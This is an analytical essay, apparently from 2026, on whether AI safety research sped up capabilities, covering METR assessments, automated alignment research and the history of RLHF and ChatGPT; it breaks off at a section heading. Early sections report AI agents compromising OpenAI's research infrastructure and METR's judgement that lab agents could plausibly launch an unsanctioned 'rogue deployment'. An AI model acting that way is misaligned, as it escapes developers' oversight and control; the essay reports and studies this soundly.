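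By 2026, researchers had found some safety problems in capable models that they could not have found in earlier ones. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not report that any agents had done so. Researchers could not have reached this conclusion by studying the chat models of 2022, which lacked the skills and weren't working through companies' internal systems.

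OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that in July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic has studied teams of AI agents working towards a common goal, and found their solutions more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. That experiment requires agents capable enough to work together.

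These findings support the claim that safety researchers need access to frontier models more strongly than the claim that they should build them. METR doesn't train frontier models, and it was able to study four companies' models because those companies gave it access. As Hendrycks and Mazeika argued, the rest of the field will build capable models anyway.

But outside access has limits. METR later spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Other safety researchers can read METR's conclusions but can't check most of that evidence.

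### Safety-minded developers and standards

Supporters also argue that a company at the frontier can show that a safeguard works and is affordable, after which competitors can copy it and governments can require it. A company with weak models can't do this, because its safeguards have never been tested on a dangerous model. OpenAI has proposed that the frontier developers agree on safety principles and share their safety research.

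Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of the argument. It is a frontier safety framework, a company's policy on which safeguards apply once its models reach given capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets it when its overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

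Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic study, concluded from the public version of that study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of two therefore depends partly on the method, which Anthropic chooses for itself.

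METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was weak evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

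The argument for safety-minded developers partly holds. Anthropic published a standard specific enough for outsiders to say that it had been met, and gave them access to private data, which is useful to any government that wants to write a rule. Whether a company's example is enough to restrain its competitors, or even the company itself, is much less clear. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track publicly how far AI is automating AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further and called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules. They would have little reason to ask for these measures if they believed good examples were enough.

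### Using up an overhang early

An overhang is unused capacity for fast progress, such as spare computing power, that someone could later exploit suddenly. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed this possibility in a 2008 debate about how quickly AI would advance. Safety researchers later used it to argue for making progress sooner.

If the world's supply of AI chips grows on a fixed schedule, and someone will eventually find a simple technique that doubles what a model can do with them, then finding it early makes progress smoother without making the final system arrive sooner. Finding it while chips are scarce brings a modest improvement that society has years to adjust to, whereas finding it ten years later produces a much more powerful system almost overnight.

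Christiano applied this reasoning to language-model agents, where he wrote that weak investment creates "dry tinder", because investment will surge once the incentives rise and produce the easy improvements all at once. He argued that avoiding RLHF would likewise leave people underestimating AI for longer, followed by "faster and more abrupt change later as people realize they've been wrong". He also thought it significantly better for transformative AI to come from $10 billion training runs than from $1 billion ones, since spending that starts low has more room to rise quickly.

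Ngo's main objection is that the schedule isn't fixed, because doing something earlier usually lets people do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up its own improvement, in which case early progress compounds. An overhang argument works only if something else holds progress back, and Ngo noticed that people tended to assume the limit was whichever input they weren't speeding up themselves. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". Some safety advocates worked on faster algorithms, some on public understanding of what AI can do, and some on making it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. Each effort might be harmless if the other inputs were holding progress back, but together the efforts leave very little to hold it back.

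The supply of chips was the most plausible remaining limit. Ngo replies that success in AI attracts the money to expand that supply, and cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of real growth in the American economy in the first nine months of 2025. Some safety researchers now also take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software fast enough for runaway progress without more chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but points out that people who do can hardly justify earlier software progress as a way of using up spare hardware.

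Recent measurements mostly support Ngo. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. The argument for early progress depends on this kind of compounding not happening. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. These findings undermine the claim that using up an overhang early leaves the later schedule unchanged, though they don't refute the existence of overhangs.

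OpenAI's experience in August 2026 bears on a related worry, that slowing down creates an overhang of computing power that allows a later burst. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%, while work on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Most of the freed computing power was therefore used elsewhere, but OpenAI could presumably switch it back to Astra as soon as it lifted the restrictions. A limit on one class of model can therefore still leave an overhang for that class. The figures cover a single week at one company, and a limit on all large training runs might work differently.

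### Handing alignment research to the models

In August 2022 OpenAI published a plan to train models with human feedback, train other models to help people judge answers that are hard to check, and eventually train models to do much of the work of alignment research, and do it better than people. Each generation of models would only have to align the next, so OpenAI would not need a method that worked on systems of any intelligence. OpenAI conceded that even the least capable models able to help might be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned. In 2023 Jan Leike, one of the plan's writers, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever started a team to build an automated alignment researcher. The company disbanded the team the following year.

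OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

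The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so these figures may partly reflect staff getting better at choosing what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI researchers still complained about the agents' judgement in research.

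Anthropic has tested whether agents can do alignment research in particular. The task was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Anthropic scored the results by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's full score − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60 and the strong model could score 80, for example, a student that scores 70 has recovered half of the gap. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after seven days of work on four existing methods. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days, sharing their findings and code, and recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. But The Decoder reported that the improvement, which the agents had found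 using small models and one dataset, did not carry over to Anthropic's production models.

A second experiment used problems closer to ordinary safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents trained models to avoid ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with requests meant to bypass a model's safeguards. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 until its alignment scores nearly matched those of the released model. The training used about 2,400 examples, hundreds of times fewer than some published methods. The comparison covers only those ten failures, all of which researchers already knew how to measure.

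Many of the most important alignment problems have no such measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that a plan like OpenAI's could persuade people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely give an AI the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about behaviour when the stakes are high. People make mistakes in such judgements too, but AIs that share training and data are more likely to make the same mistake.

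Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million, but if they all share a blind spot, it is 20%. Automated research also produces far more results than people can read, which makes a shared error harder to notice. In a small example from mathematics, OpenAI released a collection of AI-written results in October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematicians at least have a reliable way to find such errors.

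### Alignment researcher or capabilities researcher

OpenAI's September report says that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". A company that builds an automated safety researcher likewise gets an automated capabilities researcher. Both jobs involve reading papers, writing code, running experiments and working out why a training run failed, and the same agent can do either under different instructions. OpenAI's figures classify agents' work by stage, such as designing, building, running or analysing, and don't separate safety from capabilities work. An agent that monitors a training run, for example, may be serving either purpose.

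Automation may even favour capabilities research over alignment research, because agents do best on tasks where success can be scored. Capabilities research has many such tasks, but the hardest alignment questions have no such score. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic likewise applies to clearly defined tasks.

Proponents give three reasons to automate safety research even if doing so also helps capabilities research. Anthropic argues that AI is beginning to build itself anyway, so safety researchers need to automate their work to keep pace. On this view the extra help to capabilities is small, because companies would have automated that research regardless. That is plausible for an outside safety group that uses existing agents, but less so for a company that is building better ones. Anthropic also argues that agents could take over well-specified problems, leaving its researchers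 more time for vaguer and riskier ideas that need human judgement. Leike argues that alignment is a less mature field than machine learning, so an AI that is good at clarifying basic concepts would help alignment more. This would be a real difference between automated alignment researchers and automated capabilities researchers, but agents have so far succeeded on tasks where other people had already clarified the concepts.

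Soares's distinction between parallel and serial work suggests another test, which is whether AI agents can speed up the serial work. Anthropic hopes that thousands of agents working in parallel could compress months of human research into hours. That would speed up the parallel work, but it would shorten the serial chains only if the agents also made each step faster. Cotra thinks AI is now doing something like this for capabilities research, and very roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers work as though they had ten days for every calendar day. If alignment researchers get the same speed-up, they can finish a long chain of work sooner, but faster capabilities research also brings the deadline closer. OpenAI hopes that automated research will help solve alignment, but it wrote in its September report that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

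## The case that safety research ended up speeding capabilities

People had argued for years about how much safety research might speed up AI, and by 2026 they had a decade of history to check. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo concludes from that history that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing the frontier at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and argues that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. The alignment community had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but Ngo thinks its most influential members mainly advanced capabilities.

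Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021 and saw part of this from the inside, so the essay is a good source on who argued for what, though much of it relies on memory. Ngo doesn't claim to have behaved better than the people the essay criticises. Ngo joined OpenAI in large part for the prestige and, like most of its alignment researchers, didn't criticise the company in public.

Ngo blames researchers' habit of justifying their projects by predicted effects on the world, which left plenty of room for self-deception. Ngo also blames politeness, because colleagues almost never pointed out when a powerful person's justification was weak. Ngo isn't confident that faster AI has been bad for the world, but argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, and neither should a community that won't hold them to account.

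### What happened at the three companies

Two authors from outside the field had already noticed that safety arguments seemed to backfire. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that the scaling favoured by Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano proved to be "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Mallaby was writing about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Ngo reports, as a correction, that Christiano told him he had not supported scaling it up.

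According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei reasoned that because nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would come, OpenAI should build systems that posed some of the same difficulties and learn to handle those. Hao objects that this makes sense only if AGI is inevitable, and that OpenAI's huge models were far from inevitable, because only OpenAI had the billionaire backing, the ideology and Sam Altman's gift for raising money. Ngo thinks Hao goes too far, because computing power was steadily getting cheaper and someone else would eventually have built large language models. On Ngo's view, safety researchers brought these models about sooner, and the dispute is about how much sooner.

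The OpenAI researchers had started with more ambitious ideas. Around 2018 they were discussing "scalable oversight", or ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check unaided. Christiano proposed combining many imitations of a human into a more capable system, which he hoped would stay as safe as its parts. Irving proposed having AI systems debate each other. But the engineering that they and Amodei did was mostly RLHF, which trains models on people's preferences, and Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done very little of it differently. Ngo knows of only two attempts at scalable oversight at OpenAI that were more principled, and neither got very far.

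Amodei led the scaling from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which used 10,000 specialised chips, and released a paper on scaling laws, the regular way language models improve with more data and computing power. Ngo credits that paper with alerting academic researchers to the possibility of AGI. His essay originally cited it as proof that Amodei wouldn't hold anything back, but he withdrew that claim after a commenter pointed to evidence that OpenAI had kept the paper unpublished for about six months.

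DeepMind is the clearest example because it had planned a different route to AGI. Its senior scientists had strong views about which algorithms would lead to AGI, and the few who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to need a body, or at least a simulated one. One team was developing a vast virtual world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat each other as animals do. The company paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Then Irving arrived from OpenAI, knowing that OpenAI had far larger unreleased models, and argued that language already contained what humans had learned from living in the physical world. In 2020, Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

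Irving later led Sparrow, a chat model trained with RLHF that was presented in its paper as an improvement in alignment. Demis Hassabis, who had doubted that the method would work, said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." According to Ngo, Sparrow was important for the later development of Gemini, DeepMind's main line of models. Irving, a safety researcher, thus seems to have changed the direction of a rich and capable laboratory. It is less clear how long the change would have taken without him, since OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and DeepMind could hardly have ignored it for long.

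Some safety researchers had reason to welcome the change because they thought language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. Ngo finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that alignment researchers at all three companies went on to scale the models up and then add RLHF. He argues that people who feared reinforcement learning should have been slow to apply it to language models.

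Ngo points out that Anthropic had to build a language assistant before it could start to align one. The company then trained an assistant with RLHF, much like those at OpenAI and DeepMind, and developed Constitutional AI, which replaced much of the human feedback with AI feedback. Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike had justified RLHF as a first step towards something better, but Ngo writes that "this next thing never came". Instead, Anthropic left more and more of the checking to its models.

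Ngo also complains that work on "harmlessness" was largely about offensive speech and social bias, and so brought political judgements under the heading of alignment. "Alignment" now covered making a product pleasant, keeping it out of trouble and preventing a loss of human control. Ngo exempts some of Anthropic's early research, especially Chris Olah's work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, and credits the company for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

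### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. RLHF goes further, and usually starts from a model that has already had this training:

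1. People compare answers. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a labeller picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

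In the second step, developers commonly assume that the scores determine the labellers' choices in this way:

probability that a labeller prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability that a labeller chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as likely as possible.

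In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, to stop the language model from drifting too far from where it started:

score − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model ÷ its probability under the old one)

The number β sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the language model tends to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly, and its answers get worse by human standards while their scores keep rising.

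Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, and once the reward model exists it can score millions of answers without human help, which makes the method commercially attractive. Its weakness as a safety measure is that it rewards whatever looks good to the labellers, including wrong answers they miss.

### From the 2017 paper to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained and stood by the reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. The plan was to get a simple method working and then study how it failed. From the beginning, Christiano expected trouble wherever people couldn't judge the consequences of an AI's actions, or where an AI might behave well until it could do irreversible damage. Most machine learning researchers at the time ignored these deeper problems because they thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical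 anyway. A working system would remove that reason for ignoring them.

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also gives the early history. When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, one option was to use a computer program in place of human judges. Amodei, then Christiano's manager, argued that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The resulting 2017 paper described teaching agents simple behaviours in toy environments, which worked better than the team had expected. An attempt that year to do the same with a language model didn't look promising enough to continue.

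Irving joined in mid-2017 and started a larger team in 2018 to fine-tune language models. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and he eventually ran the company's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). The team refined the method in a paper on summarising text until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe then led the work to apply it, which produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

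A second line of work came from John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning. He mostly worked on reinforcement learning but had also co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By 2021 he was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting this as alignment research, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. One commenter on Ngo's essay, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team but stayed off WebGPT, recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad.

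ChatGPT, released in November 2022, grew out of both projects. Ngo understands that it inherited much of WebGPT's code and drew on ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at UBS could not recall a consumer internet product growing faster in the past twenty years.

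### The small model that people preferred

The best-known measurement of RLHF's effect comes from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Ngo cites this result against Christiano's claim that RLHF made little difference to the business. If users value a change in training more than a hundredfold increase in size, it's hard to call that change minor.

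The comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT was also trained by supervised fine-tuning on examples written by people. Ngo believes the larger model had supervised fine-tuning too, in which case the result would show what RLHF adds to it. If the larger model didn't, the result reflects the combined effect of both methods, and imitating the examples alone might account for much of it.

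Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told Ngo that the hundredfold figure was probably inflated because InstructGPT had been trained on the preferences of labellers. A model tuned to the tastes of a small group will do well when similar people judge it, and may do less well with the public. Ngo first answered that this made little difference. When a commenter pressed the point, Ngo conceded that correcting for it might bring the figure "a long way down", and made the narrower complaint that Christiano's retrospective should have discussed such a striking result from OpenAI.

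The charge that RLHF sped AI up depends on how many people would have used a chatbot without RLHF and how much investors would have spent, and a preference between two answers doesn't measure either of these.

### Was imitation good enough?

Christiano argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He thought it succeeded because it was a conversational assistant for ordinary users instead of a tool for programmers, because it was easy to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. In his view, the public would soon have noticed anyway, probably with GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

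Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, disagreed in the comments, arguing that RLHF was practically the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and that it gave developers much finer control, including over whether a chatbot says controversial things. Habryka thought embarrassing remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, and that writing enough good examples for a model to imitate would have been a much more laborious way to prevent them.

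Comparing two of OpenAI's models comes close to testing how much reinforcement learning adds over imitation. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* worked out from OpenAI's documentation that text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, while text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One commenter had run small Turing tests on the older model and found it unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue from its first day.

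Even this test is imperfect, because the newer model may have had different training data, and the older one was already trained on human ratings, which some people count as a form of RLHF. The test therefore compares two ways of using human feedback, and provides little evidence about what would have happened if nobody had worked on human feedback.

A few weeks later Habryka found what looked like better evidence in Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft had launched in its Bing search engine, which was soon producing what Ngo calls "fairly unhinged outputs". An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF determined whether a company could sell such a product. Another commenter blamed poor training in general. Sydney repeated itself a lot, but text-davinci-002 and Google's early-2022 chat model LaMDA didn't, though neither was trained with RLHF.

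One participant suggested that RLHF may improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent terrible ones. That would reconcile most of these observations. Ordinary tests measure average quality, so they would show only a small gain, while a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot under its name cares a lot about the worst answers. If so, Christiano was roughly right about quality and Habryka about what was holding products back. Sydney is still weak evidence for Habryka's view, because nobody outside Microsoft knew how the company had trained it.

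### What would have happened anyway

Christiano's main defence is that other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He expected that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good without the earlier work. Safety researchers are also a small share of the field, so they should account for a small share of its progress. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post from the period, estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 or more people working on machine learning. It counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400.

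In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his contribution to RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over the period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called these wild guesses. A few days seemed to him a small harm compared with the benefit of getting research on harder alignment problems started, particularly because he thought delay would create an overhang.

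Habryka doubted that anyone else was close to developing RLHF. As far as Habryka knew, Anthropic was the only other capabilities lab that had set up its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka didn't count Schulman as an independent inventor either, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

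Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano first called this unreasonable because many other things, such as GPT-3 and Google's decisions, also deserved credit for the boom. But Habryka was counting all AI spending by large companies, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Once this was clear, Christiano was willing to accept the estimate, since $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that total.

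They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT sped up AGI. Christiano estimated that AGI would come 1 to 4 weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and because ChatGPT might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. None of these figures comes from a model that anyone could check, but the two estimates differ by only a couple of months or so, even though Christiano and Habryka were so opposed in tone.

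The thread also cleared up a confusion about credit. If two people found a company that neither could have founded alone, each can claim credit for the whole company, so their separate effects add up to twice the total. When people could replace each other, their separate effects add up to less than the total. If three teams would each have launched a chatbot within a month of the others, removing any one of them delays chatbots by only a month at most, but removing all three might delay them by years.

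Ngo thinks the second case is what happened. In 2022 the three systems most like ChatGPT were at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and people who cared about alignment were deeply involved in all of them. When researchers at one company told themselves that someone else would do it, that other person was most likely someone with the same worries, making the same excuse. Ngo suggests that people should make such decisions as if they were choosing for a much wider group than themselves.

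The participants are imagining different worlds without the safety researchers' work. Christiano removes one person's contribution and leaves Schulman and everyone else in place. Habryka also removes the people Christiano might have persuaded, and assumes that no adequate substitute for RLHF was ready. Ngo asks what would have happened if the whole community had held back. One commenter who thinks Ngo exaggerates allowed that the community as a whole might have sped up AI by as much as two to four years. That is compatible with Christiano's estimate of a few days for one person's contribution. Christiano's question is reasonable for judging one person's career, but Ngo's is better for judging the norms of a field.

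Christiano also conceded more than critics of RLHF usually notice. He thought the biggest miscalculation was expecting debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, when they needed models about a hundred times larger, so safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime. He also thought there was a stronger case that safety-motivated people had done harm by helping to train large language models in the first place, which is close to the main point of Ngo's later argument.

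### Replies to Ngo

One reader of an earlier essay by Ngo offered a more mundane explanation, that capabilities were simply easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. If so, any group that worked on both would have made more progress on capabilities. To prove that someone made a mistake, Ngo would have to show that another feasible course would have produced a better ratio of alignment to capabilities progress, not just that the actual ratio was poor.

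The same reader thought that drawing attention to the importance of AGI would inevitably make some people race towards it. Some would believe that AGI would be powerful but not dangerous, and others would believe in the danger and decide that they had better build it first. The founding of DeepMind supports this, since its founders met an investor through the founder of the Singularity Institute. But the argument isn't much comfort to the safety community, because it means that warnings sped AI up before any alignment researcher trained a language model. It also leaves open how much more the people who gave the warnings sped AI up by going to work on the models themselves.

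A commenter on *What just happened?* answered the point about ratios by separating two comparisons. At today's level of capabilities, alignment would probably be in a worse state if the safety community had never existed, but in a better one if its members had all refused to do capabilities work, since most of Anthropic's staff might have been doing safety research. The community could therefore have done more for alignment than if it had never existed and still have failed by the standard it set itself.

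Others defended the decision to build, arguing that Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have continued AI research, though more slowly, if everyone worried about extinction had stayed away. One commenter doubted that the extra years would have helped, because the heads of the leading companies would never have spoken publicly about the danger, people who warned politicians about it would have looked like complete outsiders, and alignment researchers would have been afraid to work on anything useful. Another reader thought Anthropic's existence was good for the world, on the grounds that it has done more alignment research than the company that would have taken its place, and that it would probably support a pause.

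Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the most detailed reply. Marks saw Christiano's choices as ones Marks would also have made, and accepted that if they had made things worse, that would be a reason to change course. But Marks argued that Ngo had counted the harms and hardly looked at the benefits: current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for tasks that can't be checked automatically, including much of safety research. Marks added that alignment research will nearly always help to sell AI, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults.

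Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck, which seems too hasty. Marks thinks all of these benefits probably owe a lot to today's AI being built out of language models. If that is right, Irving's campaign at DeepMind, one of the clearest examples of a safety researcher speeding up AI, may also be one of the most useful things a safety researcher has done. By Ngo's own account, DeepMind had previously been breeding agents to hunt each other in a simulated world, which doesn't sound safer.

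Anthropic justifies being at the frontier partly by the need to keep up with less careful rivals, but Ngo points out that Amodei's scaling work at OpenAI did much to start the race. Amodei may still be the right person to deal with a race he helped start, but outsiders have reason to examine the next such justification more closely than the last.

Ngo also conceded a point after a commenter recalled that Yudkowsky, no ally of OpenAI, had liked the company's paper on summarising text. Its researchers had realised that their method would fail if they optimised too hard against the reward model, and had measured where this happened. Ngo called this surprising and said it brought the RLHF work slightly closer to being "a reasonable bet at the time".

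### What evidence could decide

An AI company could answer the narrowest question, how much RLHF added to ChatGPT. It could train two copies of the same base model at the same cost, one purely by imitation and the other with RLHF, and let the public use both. Scores on standard tests wouldn't be enough, so the company would mainly need to compare how often each copy produced disastrous output and how many people kept using it.

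Company records could show whether others were about to build the same thing. If teams at Google or Meta with no particular interest in alignment had a chat assistant close to release in late 2022, Christiano's account would be much stronger. Google had a capable chat model, LaMDA, by early 2022 without using RLHF, but had not turned it into a mass-market product when ChatGPT appeared. Records showing that Google had no plans to do so would favour Habryka and Ngo.

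Cases where safety-minded people held back come closest to an experiment on whether doing so slows AI progress. The pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, more than a year before it became common. Ngo understands that Janus kept fairly quiet about it to avoid speeding up AI. A commenter who had pushed the open research group EleutherAI to do the same is no longer sure that it mattered. Anthropic held back Claude, but ChatGPT came out anyway. These examples suggest that one person or company holding back causes only a short delay. They can't show what would happen if everyone held back, and they leave out any withheld idea that nobody else has found yet.

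Even a precise figure for the speed-up wouldn't settle whether the work was worth it. In the discussion, Ngo admitted being unable to show that this work did more harm than good, because its defenders rely on comparisons with worlds that nobody can observe. Ngo would therefore treat such a defence as rationalisation unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity, for example by publicly opposing an employer. The commenter on the other side agreed that rationalisation was common but thought this rule would exclude too many good plans, and preferred a community whose members keep trying to estimate the effects of their actions, even if they do it badly.

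## The case that separation cut safety off from science, ethics and engineering

Christiano, Habryka and Ngo disagree about how much safety researchers sped AI up, but all three judge the field by its effect on AI progress. Other critics worry more about what safety researchers failed to learn. They think the field kept close ties with the people building AI but had little contact with people who study discrimination, accidents in complex systems, or how humans behave around machines. If these critics are right, safety researchers have repeated other fields' mistakes and built safeguards against only part of the harm AI can do.

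Distance from science, ethics and engineering doesn't by itself prove that safety research missed anything useful. Safety researchers could have read work from those fields without ever meeting the people who wrote it, and the fields may not have had what safety researchers needed. Researchers have made a fair attempt at measuring the distance, but there is much less evidence about what harm it did.

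### How the community passed on its ideas

Shazeda Ahmed studied the safety community with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. They published their paper in a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. The issue had a critical slant. Its introduction, quoted in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications.

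Ahmed and her co-authors used the idea of an epistemic culture, meaning the values and habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one community. Its members shared an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously in deciding what to do now).

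The study examined four channels through which this community developed and spread its ideas. Web forums and career advice brought people in and helped them choose jobs. Forecasts of when powerful AI might arrive gave them a sense of how urgent the work was. Research papers turned moral concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions rewarded work on questions the community cared about. The study illustrates this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student returns to the forums to read papers on making those models safer.

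Most academic disciplines also train their own recruits and award their own prizes. Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to study other communities, including AI ethics, so their study can't show that safety researchers were more closed than anyone else. Their more distinctive point is that the community taught a moral conviction and a research method together. Someone who learns from the same few people both that AI may kill everyone and how to investigate whether it will has fewer chances to hear a well-informed objection.

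The study also found that members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community was less isolated in spreading its ideas than in forming them.

### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

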